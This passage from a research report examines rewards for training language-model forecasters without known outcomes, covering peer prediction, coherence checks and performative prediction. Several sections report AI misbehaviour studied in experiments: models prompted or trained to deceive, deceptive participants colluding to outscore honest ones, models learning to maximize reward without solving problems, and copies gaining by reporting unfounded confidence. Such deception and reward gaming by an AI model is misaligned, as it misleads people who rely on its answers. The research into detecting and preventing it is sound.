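- **A common prior.** Copies of one model probably satisfy this better than people do.
- **Readable reports.** Each possible piece of evidence must lead to a different forecast, so that later forecasters can infer what earlier ones saw. Copies may be good at this too, though their forecasts vary randomly.
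- **Evidence that is independent given the outcome.** Copies share training data and often find the same articles, so this assumption fails.
- **One report each.** The developer can limit each copy to one report, but training changes all the copies together.

The market can become extremely overconfident when the copies' evidence isn't independent. Suppose ten copies read the same article, which points to the right answer 80% of the time. If each copy treats the earlier reports as separate evidence, each report multiplies the odds by four, and the market ends above 99.999%. Every scored copy earns a positive payment for raising the forecast, whether or not the article was right. If the copies knew they had read the same article, they would stop at 80%.

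Training the copies together also weakens the argument about constant reports. The proof assumes that one forecaster changes strategy while the others don't, but updating the model changes the strategy in every position. Suppose the available evidence justifies moving only from 50% to 60%. Honest copies would earn a total of about 0.02. If the first copy jumped to 99% and the rest repeated it, the first would earn 0.64 and the others nothing. A model trained in all positions would therefore earn about 30 times more reward on average by reporting unfounded confidence than by reporting honestly.

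Using different models with different sources would make the evidence more independent. Srinivasan and colleagues also suggest ending the market with k trusted forecasters, if the organiser has them. Honesty would then be the best strategy for the forecaster just before them, and so on back to the first.

### Experiments with people and models

The experiments with people came before Srinivasan and colleagues' design and tested simpler self-resolving markets. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Self-resolving information markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018) found that people traded in much the same way whether the market resolved itself or used an outside event. Ahlstrom-Vij's later comparison, *Self-resolving Information Markets*, found that the two kinds of market had practically equivalent average accuracy. When two markets differed only in how they resolved, their prices also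 moved together more closely than prices in randomly paired markets.

People may behave this way because the question gives them the most obvious way to coordinate. When the question is who will win an election, each person can expect the others to bet on who they think will win. But the players in *Trick or Treat* learned to coordinate on false reports.

Nobody appears to have published a test of the complete mechanism, with either people or models. In Maresca's simulation, language models traded sensibly and responded to interest, but the markets paid out on the actual event. The proposal calls for experiments on both resolvable and unresolvable questions. Developers could start with questions that resolve within weeks, train one group of models on the market's final forecasts and another on outcomes, and compare the two groups' calibration.

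## What happens when language models are trained on peer prediction rewards?

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) used peer prediction scores to train a language model, whereas the experiments described so far paid people or applied the scores to existing answers. Its questions came from tests of knowledge and reasoning and had known answers, so the results provide little direct evidence about forecasting. But they show how this kind of reward affects a model that has learned to give false answers.

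### How one answer helps predict another

Qiu and colleagues adapted Schoenebeck and Yu's three-person mechanism to language models. A source and a target answer the same question, and an expert predicts the target's answer before and after reading the source's. The source's reward is

log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

Participants take turns as source and target, and each participant's score is its average reward as a source. They receive no reward as targets, but they have no information about their role when they answer. The expert learns the source's and target's answering patterns from three earlier questions that both answered.

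In a conference talk, Qiu and colleagues used the example of a circle of radius 1 that rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The small circle turns 4 times, though the obvious answer is 3. Suppose the expert can't solve this and gives the target a 20% chance of answering 4 and an 80% chance of answering 3. If the source answers 4, the expert raises the target's chance of answering 4 to 40%, and if the source answers 3, the expert lowers it to 15%. The table shows the rewards for a source that has worked out the correct answer, assuming the expert's probabilities are accurate.

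| Source reports | Reward if target answers 4 (40% chance) | Reward if target answers 3 (60% chance) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.69 | −0.29 | +0.10 |
| 3 | −0.29 | +0.06 | −0.08 |

The source earns the highest reward by reporting 4, although a reward for agreement would favour 3. The expert only has to predict that the target is more likely to answer 4 when the source does, and doesn't have to work out that 4 is correct.

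### What the theorems guarantee

Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems about this reward. The first extends a result by Schoenebeck and Yu and assumes that participants and experts share a common prior. Under this assumption, it is an equilibrium for participants to answer honestly and experts to report their honest probabilities, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected reward. An honest source's expected reward is the mutual information between its answer and the target's, and the source can't increase this information by altering its answer.

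Models trained on different data are unlikely to have a common prior, so the second theorem allows priors to differ, provided that they come at random from one population and vary within limits. Let I₀ be the most that one participant's answer can change the log-probability of another's, and let L₀ be the largest difference between the log-probabilities that two priors give to the same answer. If there are A possible answers, and the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

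(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + A/δ),

then, with probability 1 − δ, no participant can gain more than ε by being dishonest while the others are honest. This version averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms.

The formula can require very large groups. Suppose I₀ and L₀ are both log 2, so that probabilities differ by at most a factor of two. With four possible answers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,000 participants and 1,000 experts. For free text of up to 1,000 characters, it requires more than a million of each. Smaller groups may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover an experiment with four participants and one expert.

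Neither theorem rules out gains for a group that deviates together. The first compares honesty only with other equilibria in which each report depends on the participant's own answer, so it doesn't cover models that all base their reports on some irrelevant feature of the question, as Dana and Eli did with the coins' serial numbers.

### Repairing a model trained to deceive

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law. They used the known answers only to measure accuracy. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. The researchers prompted one copy to give false but convincing answers. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about one-sixtieth the size.

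The researchers first deliberately lowered a model's accuracy by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy. Having a judge model grade the answers directly restored less, even when the judge was Mistral-7B, which is about 50 times the size of the expert model used for peer prediction.

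This was easier than improving a forecaster. The model could already answer many of the questions before the deceptive training, so it only had to recover that ability. The same peer prediction training barely changed an ordinary Llama model. The researchers also built the pairs before this training began, so the model could not learn new kinds of answers that score well without being true.

### Small experts and large participants

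Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones without training. Judges did worse than chance when they graded deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, presumably because the false answers persuaded them. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and it generally worked better as the size gap grew.

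Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can work out the answer alone learns little from a witness, but one who can't must rely on the witness, so an honest witness helps more and a dishonest one does more damage. The difference between the honest and dishonest witnesses' scores therefore grows.

The pattern had exceptions. With SmolLM-360M as the expert and Qwen2.5-3B as the participants, the honest participant outscored the deceptive one on 80% of questions. With Qwen2.5-3B as the expert and Qwen2.5-7B as the participants, the honest participant outscored the deceptive one on only 44%.

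The researchers produced most of the deception by prompting models to deceive. But they also tested MisleadLM, a model that had learned to mislead people from ordinary training on human feedback, and again found that weaker experts detected deception better.

The scores were much less useful for detecting mistakes made by honest models. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and whether individual answers were correct.

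| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that even a good score tends to have a low correlation with a right-or-wrong result. That doesn't explain why the correlation was negative with the largest expert, meaning that wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones.

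When they averaged the scores and the accuracy within each subject, the correlation rose to 0.50. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Questions about treaties and elections are probably more like those in the last two.

### When most of the participants deceive

In an experiment in the paper's appendix, one, two or three of the four Llama participants were deceptive. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceptive participant scored worse than the honest ones, but deceptive participants scored better when there were two or three of them. Training on the scores in those cases would have taught deception.

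The scoring was more robust to deception with a smaller expert, SmolLM-360M. Honest participants still scored higher when half were deceptive, though the results were mixed when three of the four were. The researchers also calculated what each participant would have scored by switching between honesty and deception while the others' answers stayed the same. Honesty scored higher overall, regardless of how many participants were deceptive.

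Qiu and colleagues present these as initial results on collusion, but the deceptive models didn't coordinate. Each invented its own false answers, and two false answers to a mathematics problem often differ. Models that had learned to give the same false answer would be much better at predicting one another. In the talk, Qiu and colleagues suggested large and diverse groups as a defence, but called this more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

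### Honest forecasts can still be miscalibrated

The theorems cover only whether a model reports honestly, and a model can do that while overestimating the chance of a war. Peer prediction might still improve forecasts if a model's information supports better probabilities than it usually states, but Qiu and colleagues' results don't test this.

Another problem is that peer prediction can reward a model for telling likely events from unlikely ones without calibrating its probabilities. Suppose a model says 90% whenever its evidence supports 70%, and 10% whenever its evidence supports 30%. These reports contain the same information as honest ones, so once the expert has learned the pattern, it can predict the targets just as well from them, and the model gets the same reward. The same is true of any consistent distortion that keeps different beliefs distinct. Developers could correct the probabilities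 afterwards using questions that resolve soon, but they would have to assume that the same correction works for questions that resolve years later.

The score also depends mostly on an answer's prose. In the experiments, a typical answer was 300 to 1,000 words, and the expert had to predict all of it. If a forecast ends with "30%" after 500 words of reasoning, the number is a tiny part of what the expert predicts. A source could get most of its reward by helping the expert predict which arguments the target will use.

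As in reciprocal scoring, evidence that only one participant has found may earn nothing, which Qiu and colleagues acknowledged in the talk.

### Other ways to train without answers

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, had three models judge whether a fourth model's answers were correct. For each pair of judges, a program counts how often both say "correct" (a), how often both say "incorrect" (d), and how often they disagree in each direction (b and c), then calculates the determinant, ad − bc. Suppose two judges agree on four answers, calling two correct and two incorrect. The determinant is 2 × 2 − 0 = 4. If both call all four correct, it is 4 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the judges earn nothing by agreeing without evidence. The program does this for two separate sets of answers and multiplies the results.

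The method adjusts the judges' probabilities for each label without retraining the models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' majority vote was right 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the best alternative method. But one judge had been right 83% of the time on its own before the game began, so much of the improvement may have come from the weaker judges moving towards the strongest.

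The guarantee again assumes that the judges' errors are independent. Chen, Zhu and colleagues justify this by noting that the judges run separately, but separate judges can still make the same mistakes. The proof that the judges improve over time also assumes they start close to honest reporting.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a single model. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels in which each is easy to predict from the rest. If yᵢ is the label for question xᵢ, the search tries to maximize

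α Σ log P(yᵢ, given xᵢ and all the other labelled questions) − number of contradictions,

where α sets the weight on predictability. Giving every question the same label would make the labels very predictable, so the method also penalizes simple contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one mathematics problem as correct.

Fine-tuning on these labels worked as well as fine-tuning on correct ones in tests of mathematics and common misconceptions. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched a version trained with human labels. But the method can only find concepts that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

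*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that debate between models, repeated training on a model's own labels, and this method all search for much the same thing, the set of answers that is most likely as a whole under the original model. The paper's theory predicts that they will succeed when the original model closely approximates the process that generated the data. If the original model's predictions about the 2040s are consistent but wrong, these methods have no mechanism for correcting them.

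Later work made the results look less impressive. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026) that a much simpler method achieved 91–99% of the improvement from fine-tuning on correct labels. When the number of examples increased from 2,000 to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved accuracy by about ten more points, but the simple methods mostly gained nothing or fell to 50–55% accuracy.

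They also had trouble reproducing Wen and colleagues' results. In one attempt, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. A developer without the correct answers wouldn't have known when to stop.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested related methods under less favourable conditions. When they asked whether politicians' statements were true, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless computer commands, most methods became poor at recognising malicious ones. When they mixed mathematics problems with political opinions, which have no correct answer, the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. Long-range forecasting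 has all these difficulties because conventional opinion may be more prominent than the truth, most events asked about may not happen, and some questions may be too uncertain for a confident answer.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to peer prediction. Three small models answer a mathematics problem in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer is used in place of the correct answer. The program calculates r, the amount by which each earlier answer raises the log-probability of the last one. It then trains each model on its own answer with weight 1/(1 + e^(r/3)), so an answer with r = 3 gets a weight of 0.27 and one with r = −3 gets 0.73.

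Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three tests. It is unclear why the weighting helps, because training a model on its own answer makes that answer more likely, and the method does this most strongly for answers that predicted the final answer badly. The models also trained on the test problems, though without seeing the correct answers.

Longer training can undo early gains. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded models for matching the majority of their own answers. Accuracy improved at first, but the models eventually learned to maximize the reward without solving the problems, and performance collapsed completely. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute such collapses to training signals that come from a single view of the problem. A model can satisfy such signals with consistent but wrong answers.

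### How to test the method on forecasts

None of these experiments trained models to forecast, but researchers could do so now with questions that have already resolved. They would hide the outcomes during training, then use them to measure the results.

The experiment should match the situation of a developer who has outcomes for short questions but not for long ones. Researchers could first train a model on the outcomes of questions that resolve within 30 days. They would then make several copies of the model and train each one further on questions that resolve in six to twelve months, using a different reward for each copy.

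| Reward on the long questions | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | Shows how far the short-range training carries over |
| Outcomes | Shows how much improvement is possible |
| Peer prediction | The method under test |
| Closeness to the other models' median | Shows whether peer prediction does better than copying |
| Peer prediction with targets' answers taken from other questions | Shows whether further training helps even when the reward carries no information |

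All questions should come from after the models' training data ends. Their deadlines should also have passed, to avoid favouring questions that resolve Yes early. The participants should be different models that read different articles from a frozen archive. To keep prose from dominating the score, each participant could report only which tenth of the probability scale its forecast falls in, and the expert would predict which tenth the target reports.

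The researchers would measure Brier scores on separate long-range questions and split each score into calibration error and refinement. If peer prediction doesn't penalize consistent exaggeration, refinement could improve while calibration stays the same or gets worse. They should then apply a correction learned from the short-range questions and check whether it also fixes the long-range forecasts.

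They should also decide in advance how long to train, without looking at the hidden outcomes. Picking the most accurate version afterwards would use information that a developer asking about 2040 doesn't have. Measuring the accuracy of the forecasts throughout training would show whether the peer prediction score keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall.

Further runs could introduce a known bias. The researchers might train one, two, three or all four participants to overestimate the chance of change, then see how many must be biased before the reward spreads the bias instead of correcting it. Unlike prompted lies, this bias would resemble the errors forecasters make.

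The test would need many questions. If the difference between two models' Brier scores on a question has a standard deviation of 0.15, the average difference over 900 independent questions has a standard error of 0.005. A real improvement of 0.015 would then usually be detectable, but correlated outcomes would require more questions.

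## Can logical consistency serve as a reward?

Rewards that depend on other forecasters can spread a mistake they all share. Logical consistency can be checked with only one forecaster, by testing whether the forecaster's answers to related questions contradict each other. If a model gives a treaty a 30% chance of collapsing by 2035 and a 20% chance of collapsing by 2040, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, and a developer can tell this without waiting for either question to resolve.

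### Bets that cannot lose

Forecasts are *coherent* if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that forecasts are coherent exactly when no set of bets at the odds they imply guarantees a profit. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a *Dutch book*.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example from forecasts of a stock's return on the next trading day. A model gave a 40.00% chance that the return would fall in one range and a 38.33% chance that it would fall in the neighbouring range. These add up to 78.33%, but the model gave an 81.67% chance that the return would fall in either range.

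Suppose a bettor stakes a third of a dollar on each range and a third of a dollar against the combined range. The first two bets cost 26.11 cents and the third brings in 27.22 cents. If the return falls in either range, the bettor collects 33.33 cents on one of the first two bets and pays out the same amount on the third. If it falls outside both, no bet pays out. The bettor makes 1.11 cents either way, or 0.011 per dollar staked.

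In general, let pᵢ be the forecast for event i, yᵢ the outcome (1 or 0) and bᵢ the stake, which is negative for a bet against the event. The bettor's profit is

Σ bᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ), with Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

A computer can find the stakes that maximize the worst-case profit, without knowing any outcomes. If that profit is zero, the forecasts are coherent. Otherwise, the profit equals the smallest adjustment that would make them coherent, measured by the forecast that moves the most. In the example, moving each of the three forecasts by 1.1 percentage points is enough.

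### How coherent are current models?

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 combinations of stock and date. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that these ranges can form, such as a return in either of the two middle ranges. The models answered each question in a separate session, so they couldn't see their other answers. With all its variations, the study collected 365,100 forecasts.

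The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. A more capable model may be better at both coherence and accuracy, so this correlation doesn't show that making a model more coherent would make it more accurate. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in training.

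Most of the variations used GPT-OSS-120B. Irrelevant notes from the user could increase the profit about tenfold. The largest increases came from a note that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" and from one expressing optimism, but even a remark about having had coffee that morning had a significant effect. If a note pulls every answer towards 70%, it raises the forecast probability both that an event happens and that it doesn't. Adding a relevant news headline about the company also made the forecasts less coherent.

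The researchers also asked about a single day's return 2, 5 or 10 years later, and got average profits of 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077. These are three to four times the next-day figure, but they don't rise with the horizon. The long-range prompts also told the model to assume that the stock would still be listed, and this added complexity may explain the increase. The test gave an immediate result for events in 2035.

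When the model answered all 14 next-day questions together, incoherence almost disappeared. Yang and colleagues also found that most models gave consistent probabilities to the listed outcomes of a single event. But *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) notes that a model shown all the options can make its answers coherent with simple arithmetic. A developer who rewards coherence should therefore ask the questions separately.

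### Ten consistency checks

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, had earlier tested forecasters based on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on ten specific rules. They treated each forecast as the price in a market that pays by the log score, and calculated the profit a trader could guarantee. If the model gives an event probability x and its opposite probability y, this profit is

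−2 log(√(x(1 − y)) + √((1 − x)y)).

For forecasts of 50% and 60%, the profit is about 0.010, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing a check. For forecasts of 89% and 1%, it is 0.057, although both pairs miss a total of 100% by 10 points. Andrews and Sarkar's measure would be 0.05 for both pairs. The log version is stricter about very unlikely events, where an error of a few points can change the odds by a large factor.

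The table shows the correlation between this profit and the Brier score across forecasters. A positive number means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Requirement | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
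| And | P(A and B) is no more than P(A) or P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) is no less than P(A) or P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
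| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second measure, which compares each inconsistency with the random error of a forecaster that simulates the future many times, had higher overall correlations with the Brier score, at 0.85 and 0.66. Error rates on MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency therefore seems useful for comparing forecasters before outcomes are known, though individual checks differ greatly. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028.

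### Coherent but wrong

A forecaster can be coherent and still know nothing. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a dogmatist who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. No consistency check can detect this mistake, because the forecasts never contradict one another.

A model that answers 50% to everything does almost as well. Paleka and colleagues note that it passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. It meets seven of the ten requirements in the table, failing only the "but" check and the two conditional ones. The three checks it fails were also the ones most closely related to accuracy on the news questions.

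*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) proves that coherence never guarantees calibration, but that incoherence is sometimes enough to show a model is miscalibrated. Suppose a model always gives an event and its opposite a 60% chance each. Exactly one of them happens, so the model's 60% forecasts come true half the time and are 10 points too high on average.

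Correcting the contradiction can also guarantee a better score. Changing both forecasts to 50% lowers the average Brier score from 0.26 to 0.25 whatever happens. In general, moving to the nearest coherent forecasts reduces the total squared error by at least the squared distance moved. If the forecasts are already nearly coherent, the guaranteed improvement is very small, about 0.0001 per question in the stock example.

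A reward for coherence alone doesn't even guarantee this improvement, because it doesn't require the model to choose the nearest coherent forecasts. The model would earn the same reward for changing 60% and 60% to 100% and 0% as for changing them to 50% and 50%. If it gave 100% to the wrong event half the time, its average Brier score would rise to 0.5.

### Harder checks and links to outcomes

Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing checks at random from a large set during training, so that a shortcut that passes a few of them, such as always answering 50%, fails others. The Dutch book calculation is more thorough because it finds any contradiction in a set of forecasts. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using its result as a training penalty.

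Both papers also suggest having a second model look for questions that the forecaster is likely to answer inconsistently. Andrews would include rewordings of the same question and penalize the forecaster if its answers differ. A forecaster that always says 50% would soon fail such a test, but the dogmatist would still pass. Andrews therefore recommends coherence only as a supplement to other training signals.

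Training on some resolved questions would penalize the dogmatist, and logic could then extend what the model learns from them to questions without outcomes. How much this helps depends on how closely the questions are related. Suppose a model has learned from outcomes that an event has a 5% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Coherence then requires a 95% chance that it won't. But the chance that it happens by 2040 only has to be at least 5%, so 6% and 90% are equally coherent.

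### What training for consistency has achieved

Considering related questions can help a forecaster. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* reports that the winner of a Metaculus contest for AI systems did this. For a question about whether the first drop in GDP would come in the autumn, for example, it also considered summer and winter.

Simply removing contradictions has been less successful. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer related questions, then replaced its forecasts with consistent ones calculated from the trader's best bets. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks.

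A badly designed consistency reward can make calibration much worse. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) describes a pilot study with models that choose between options based on images. Some options combined several others, and the reward for choosing an option was log q, where q was its target probability. The models learned to favour the combined options far too much, and their calibration error rose from 5.6 to between 26 and 27.3 percentage points.

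Suppose the reward is the log of the chosen option's target probability, and the targets are 60% for "A or B" and 40% for C. A model that chooses the options in those proportions gets an average reward of −0.67, but it can get log 0.6, or −0.51, by always choosing "A or B". Subtracting log p from the reward, where p is the model's own probability of choosing the option, corrects this. Matching the target proportions then gives a reward of 0, while always choosing "A or B" still gives −0.51.

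In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers visible. Its probabilities drifted at first, although it received no new evidence. Fine-tuning with a penalty for this drift substantially reduced the drift without lowering accuracy.

The most direct test on forecasting is by Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. For each question, a language model wrote several related ones, and GPT-5.1 searched for news and forecast each of them separately. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read all the forecasts and reasoning and revise each forecast. Its training penalty had three parts with about equal weight:

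- the Brier score on the original questions, whose outcomes were known
- the size of any contradictions
- the squared distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts, which discouraged large changes

On 1,587 test questions from ForecastBench, the Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.138. The table compares this method with several alternatives. The last two columns show the change in two kinds of contradiction: probabilities that don't add up to 100%, and narrower events that get higher probabilities than the broader events that include them.

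| Method | Brier score | Wrong totals | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten forecasts of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| No access to GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts, without training | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Asking GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

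The penalty made the forecasts much more consistent but no more accurate. The Brier score was slightly better without it, but the difference was well within chance. Access to the reasoning mattered much more. Yuan and colleagues explain why with an example in which a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% for both. But if the right answers are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already correct and this adjustment makes it wrong. The contradiction alone doesn't show which forecast to change, but the reasoning may.

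The Brier score improved by 20% on the opposites of the original questions, even though training never scored these opposites against outcomes. This is more encouraging for questions without outcomes, because some of what the model learned from outcomes carried over to related questions. But an event and its opposite have the closest possible logical link, and the test questions all resolved within months, so the gain may not extend to more loosely related questions or to ones that resolve years later.

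When Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster on outcomes alone, its consistency improved unevenly. On Paleka and colleagues' questions about events up to 2028, the trader's guaranteed profit fell by 75% on the "and" check and 67% on the consequence check, but rose by 46% on negation, the simplest check. Once these questions resolve, researchers can check whether the model's long-range forecasts also became more accurate.

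## What if the forecast changes the outcome?

The proof that a proper scoring rule rewards honesty assumes that an event's probability stays the same whatever the forecaster reports. Published forecasts can break this assumption. Depositors who read that a bank will probably fail may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A government that reads a forecast of an epidemic may prevent it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) calls such forecasts *performative*, a term philosophers use for statements that carry out an act, such as promises.

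### When honesty gets the worst score

Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast q that a bank will fail, and readers' reactions make the true probability

f(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.

The expected Brier penalty is then 0.1 + 0.6q(1 − q).

| Published forecast | True probability after publication | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 20% | 26% | 0.196 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 74% | 0.196 |
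| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Only the 50% forecast is still right once people have read it. Such a forecast is called a *fixed point*, because f(q) = q. The 50% forecast also gets the worst expected Brier score of any possible forecast. A forecaster can get a better score by making the outcome more predictable, and the improvement is the same whether the forecast ruins the bank or saves it.

The log score penalizes false certainty more heavily, but it has the same problem. In this example, the forecasts that score best are about 4% and 96%, which lead to true probabilities of about 13% and 87%.

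A formula shows where the incentive comes from. If the forecaster raises q slightly, the expected score changes at the rate

w(q)(f(q) − q) + f′(q)[S(q, Yes) − S(q, No)].

The first part is the usual correction towards the true probability, weighted by w(q), which differs across Turtel and colleagues' five rewards. The second part rewards influence. It is f′(q), the strength of the forecast's effect on the probability, multiplied by the difference between the forecaster's scores for Yes and for No. For the Brier score, this difference is zero only at 50%. At any other fixed point, the forecaster gains by moving the forecast slightly away from 50% if a higher forecast makes the event more likely, and slightly towards 50% if it makes the event less likely.

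Even a forecast with weak influence on the outcome can score best when it is inaccurate. Suppose that forecasting a probability q makes the true probability f(q) = 0.16 + 0.2q. The fixed point is 20%, where the forecast matches the true probability. But a forecast of 10% gets the best expected Brier score, and it makes the true probability 18%.

### Why long horizons leave more room for influence

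A forecast can change an outcome only if someone has time to read it and act. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) mentions a Covid-19 forecasting project that kept its horizons short, partly so that new public health measures would have little time to affect the number of cases. A forecast about 2040 leaves time for governments to pass laws and for companies to start or cancel projects.

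Small effects also build up. If an alarming forecast led 2% of a bank's remaining depositors to leave each month, the bank would lose 6% of its depositors in three months and 91% in ten years.

### How far the best report can be from the truth

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies how far a forecast can be from the probability that results from it. It assumes that the forecaster knows how its forecast will affect the outcome and reports whatever gets the best expected score. If the probability changes continuously with the forecast, there is at least one fixed point, a forecast that matches the probability it produces. But for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the only fixed point is not the best report. When the pattern of influence is drawn at random from a broad class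 of smooth functions, the best report is almost never a fixed point, except possibly at the ends of the scale.

On a yes-or-no question scored with the Brier score, the forecast with the best expected score differs from the probability that results from it by at most half the strength of the forecast's influence. Strength here means the most the probability can move per point of change in the forecast. If a 10-point change in the forecast never moves the probability by more than 1 point, the strength is 0.1, so the gap is at most 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

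There can also be several fixed points. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a forecast q changes the chance of a bank run to

q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the chance of a run that they produce. Their expected Brier penalties are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so even an honest forecaster would have no reason to choose 10%, which leaves the bank safer, over 90%. A forecast of 100% has the lowest expected penalty, 0.054, because it makes a run 94.6% likely.

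For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a suitable proper scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes if the strength of the forecast's influence on the outcome has a known limit. The rule's weight must grow exponentially across the probability scale. When the strength is 0.2, such a rule needs about 22,000 times as much weight at 75% as at 25% to keep the error within 1 percentage point. A model trained with it would hardly learn to correct its low forecasts. If there are several fixed points, the rule also favours either the highest or the lowest.

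With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecast has only a weak influence on the outcome, the remaining error grows at least in proportion to that influence. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random patterns of influence over five outcomes, using the Brier score. The average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.100, which is about how far off a forecast would be if it were 7 points too high on one outcome and 7 points too low on another.

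These results apply to a forecaster that takes its own influence into account. Training can instead hold the outcomes fixed, so that the model learns to match what happened after the last round of forecasts. If the newspaper publishes 90% for many banks like the one in the first example, 82% of them fail. The next forecast is 82%, the one after is about 76%, and later forecasts approach 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that several methods of this kind reach fixed points under suitable conditions. In the bank-run example, though, a first forecast above 60% eventually leads to 90%, and one below 60% leads to 10%. The final forecasts match the outcomes in both cases, but the first forecast determines how many banks suffer a run.

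In their analysis, prediction markets also end close to a fixed point if each trader has only a small effect on the price. Schitter and Abriola (2025) model such markets as games to work out how far traders' best forecasts can differ from the true probability.

### Removing the reward for predictability

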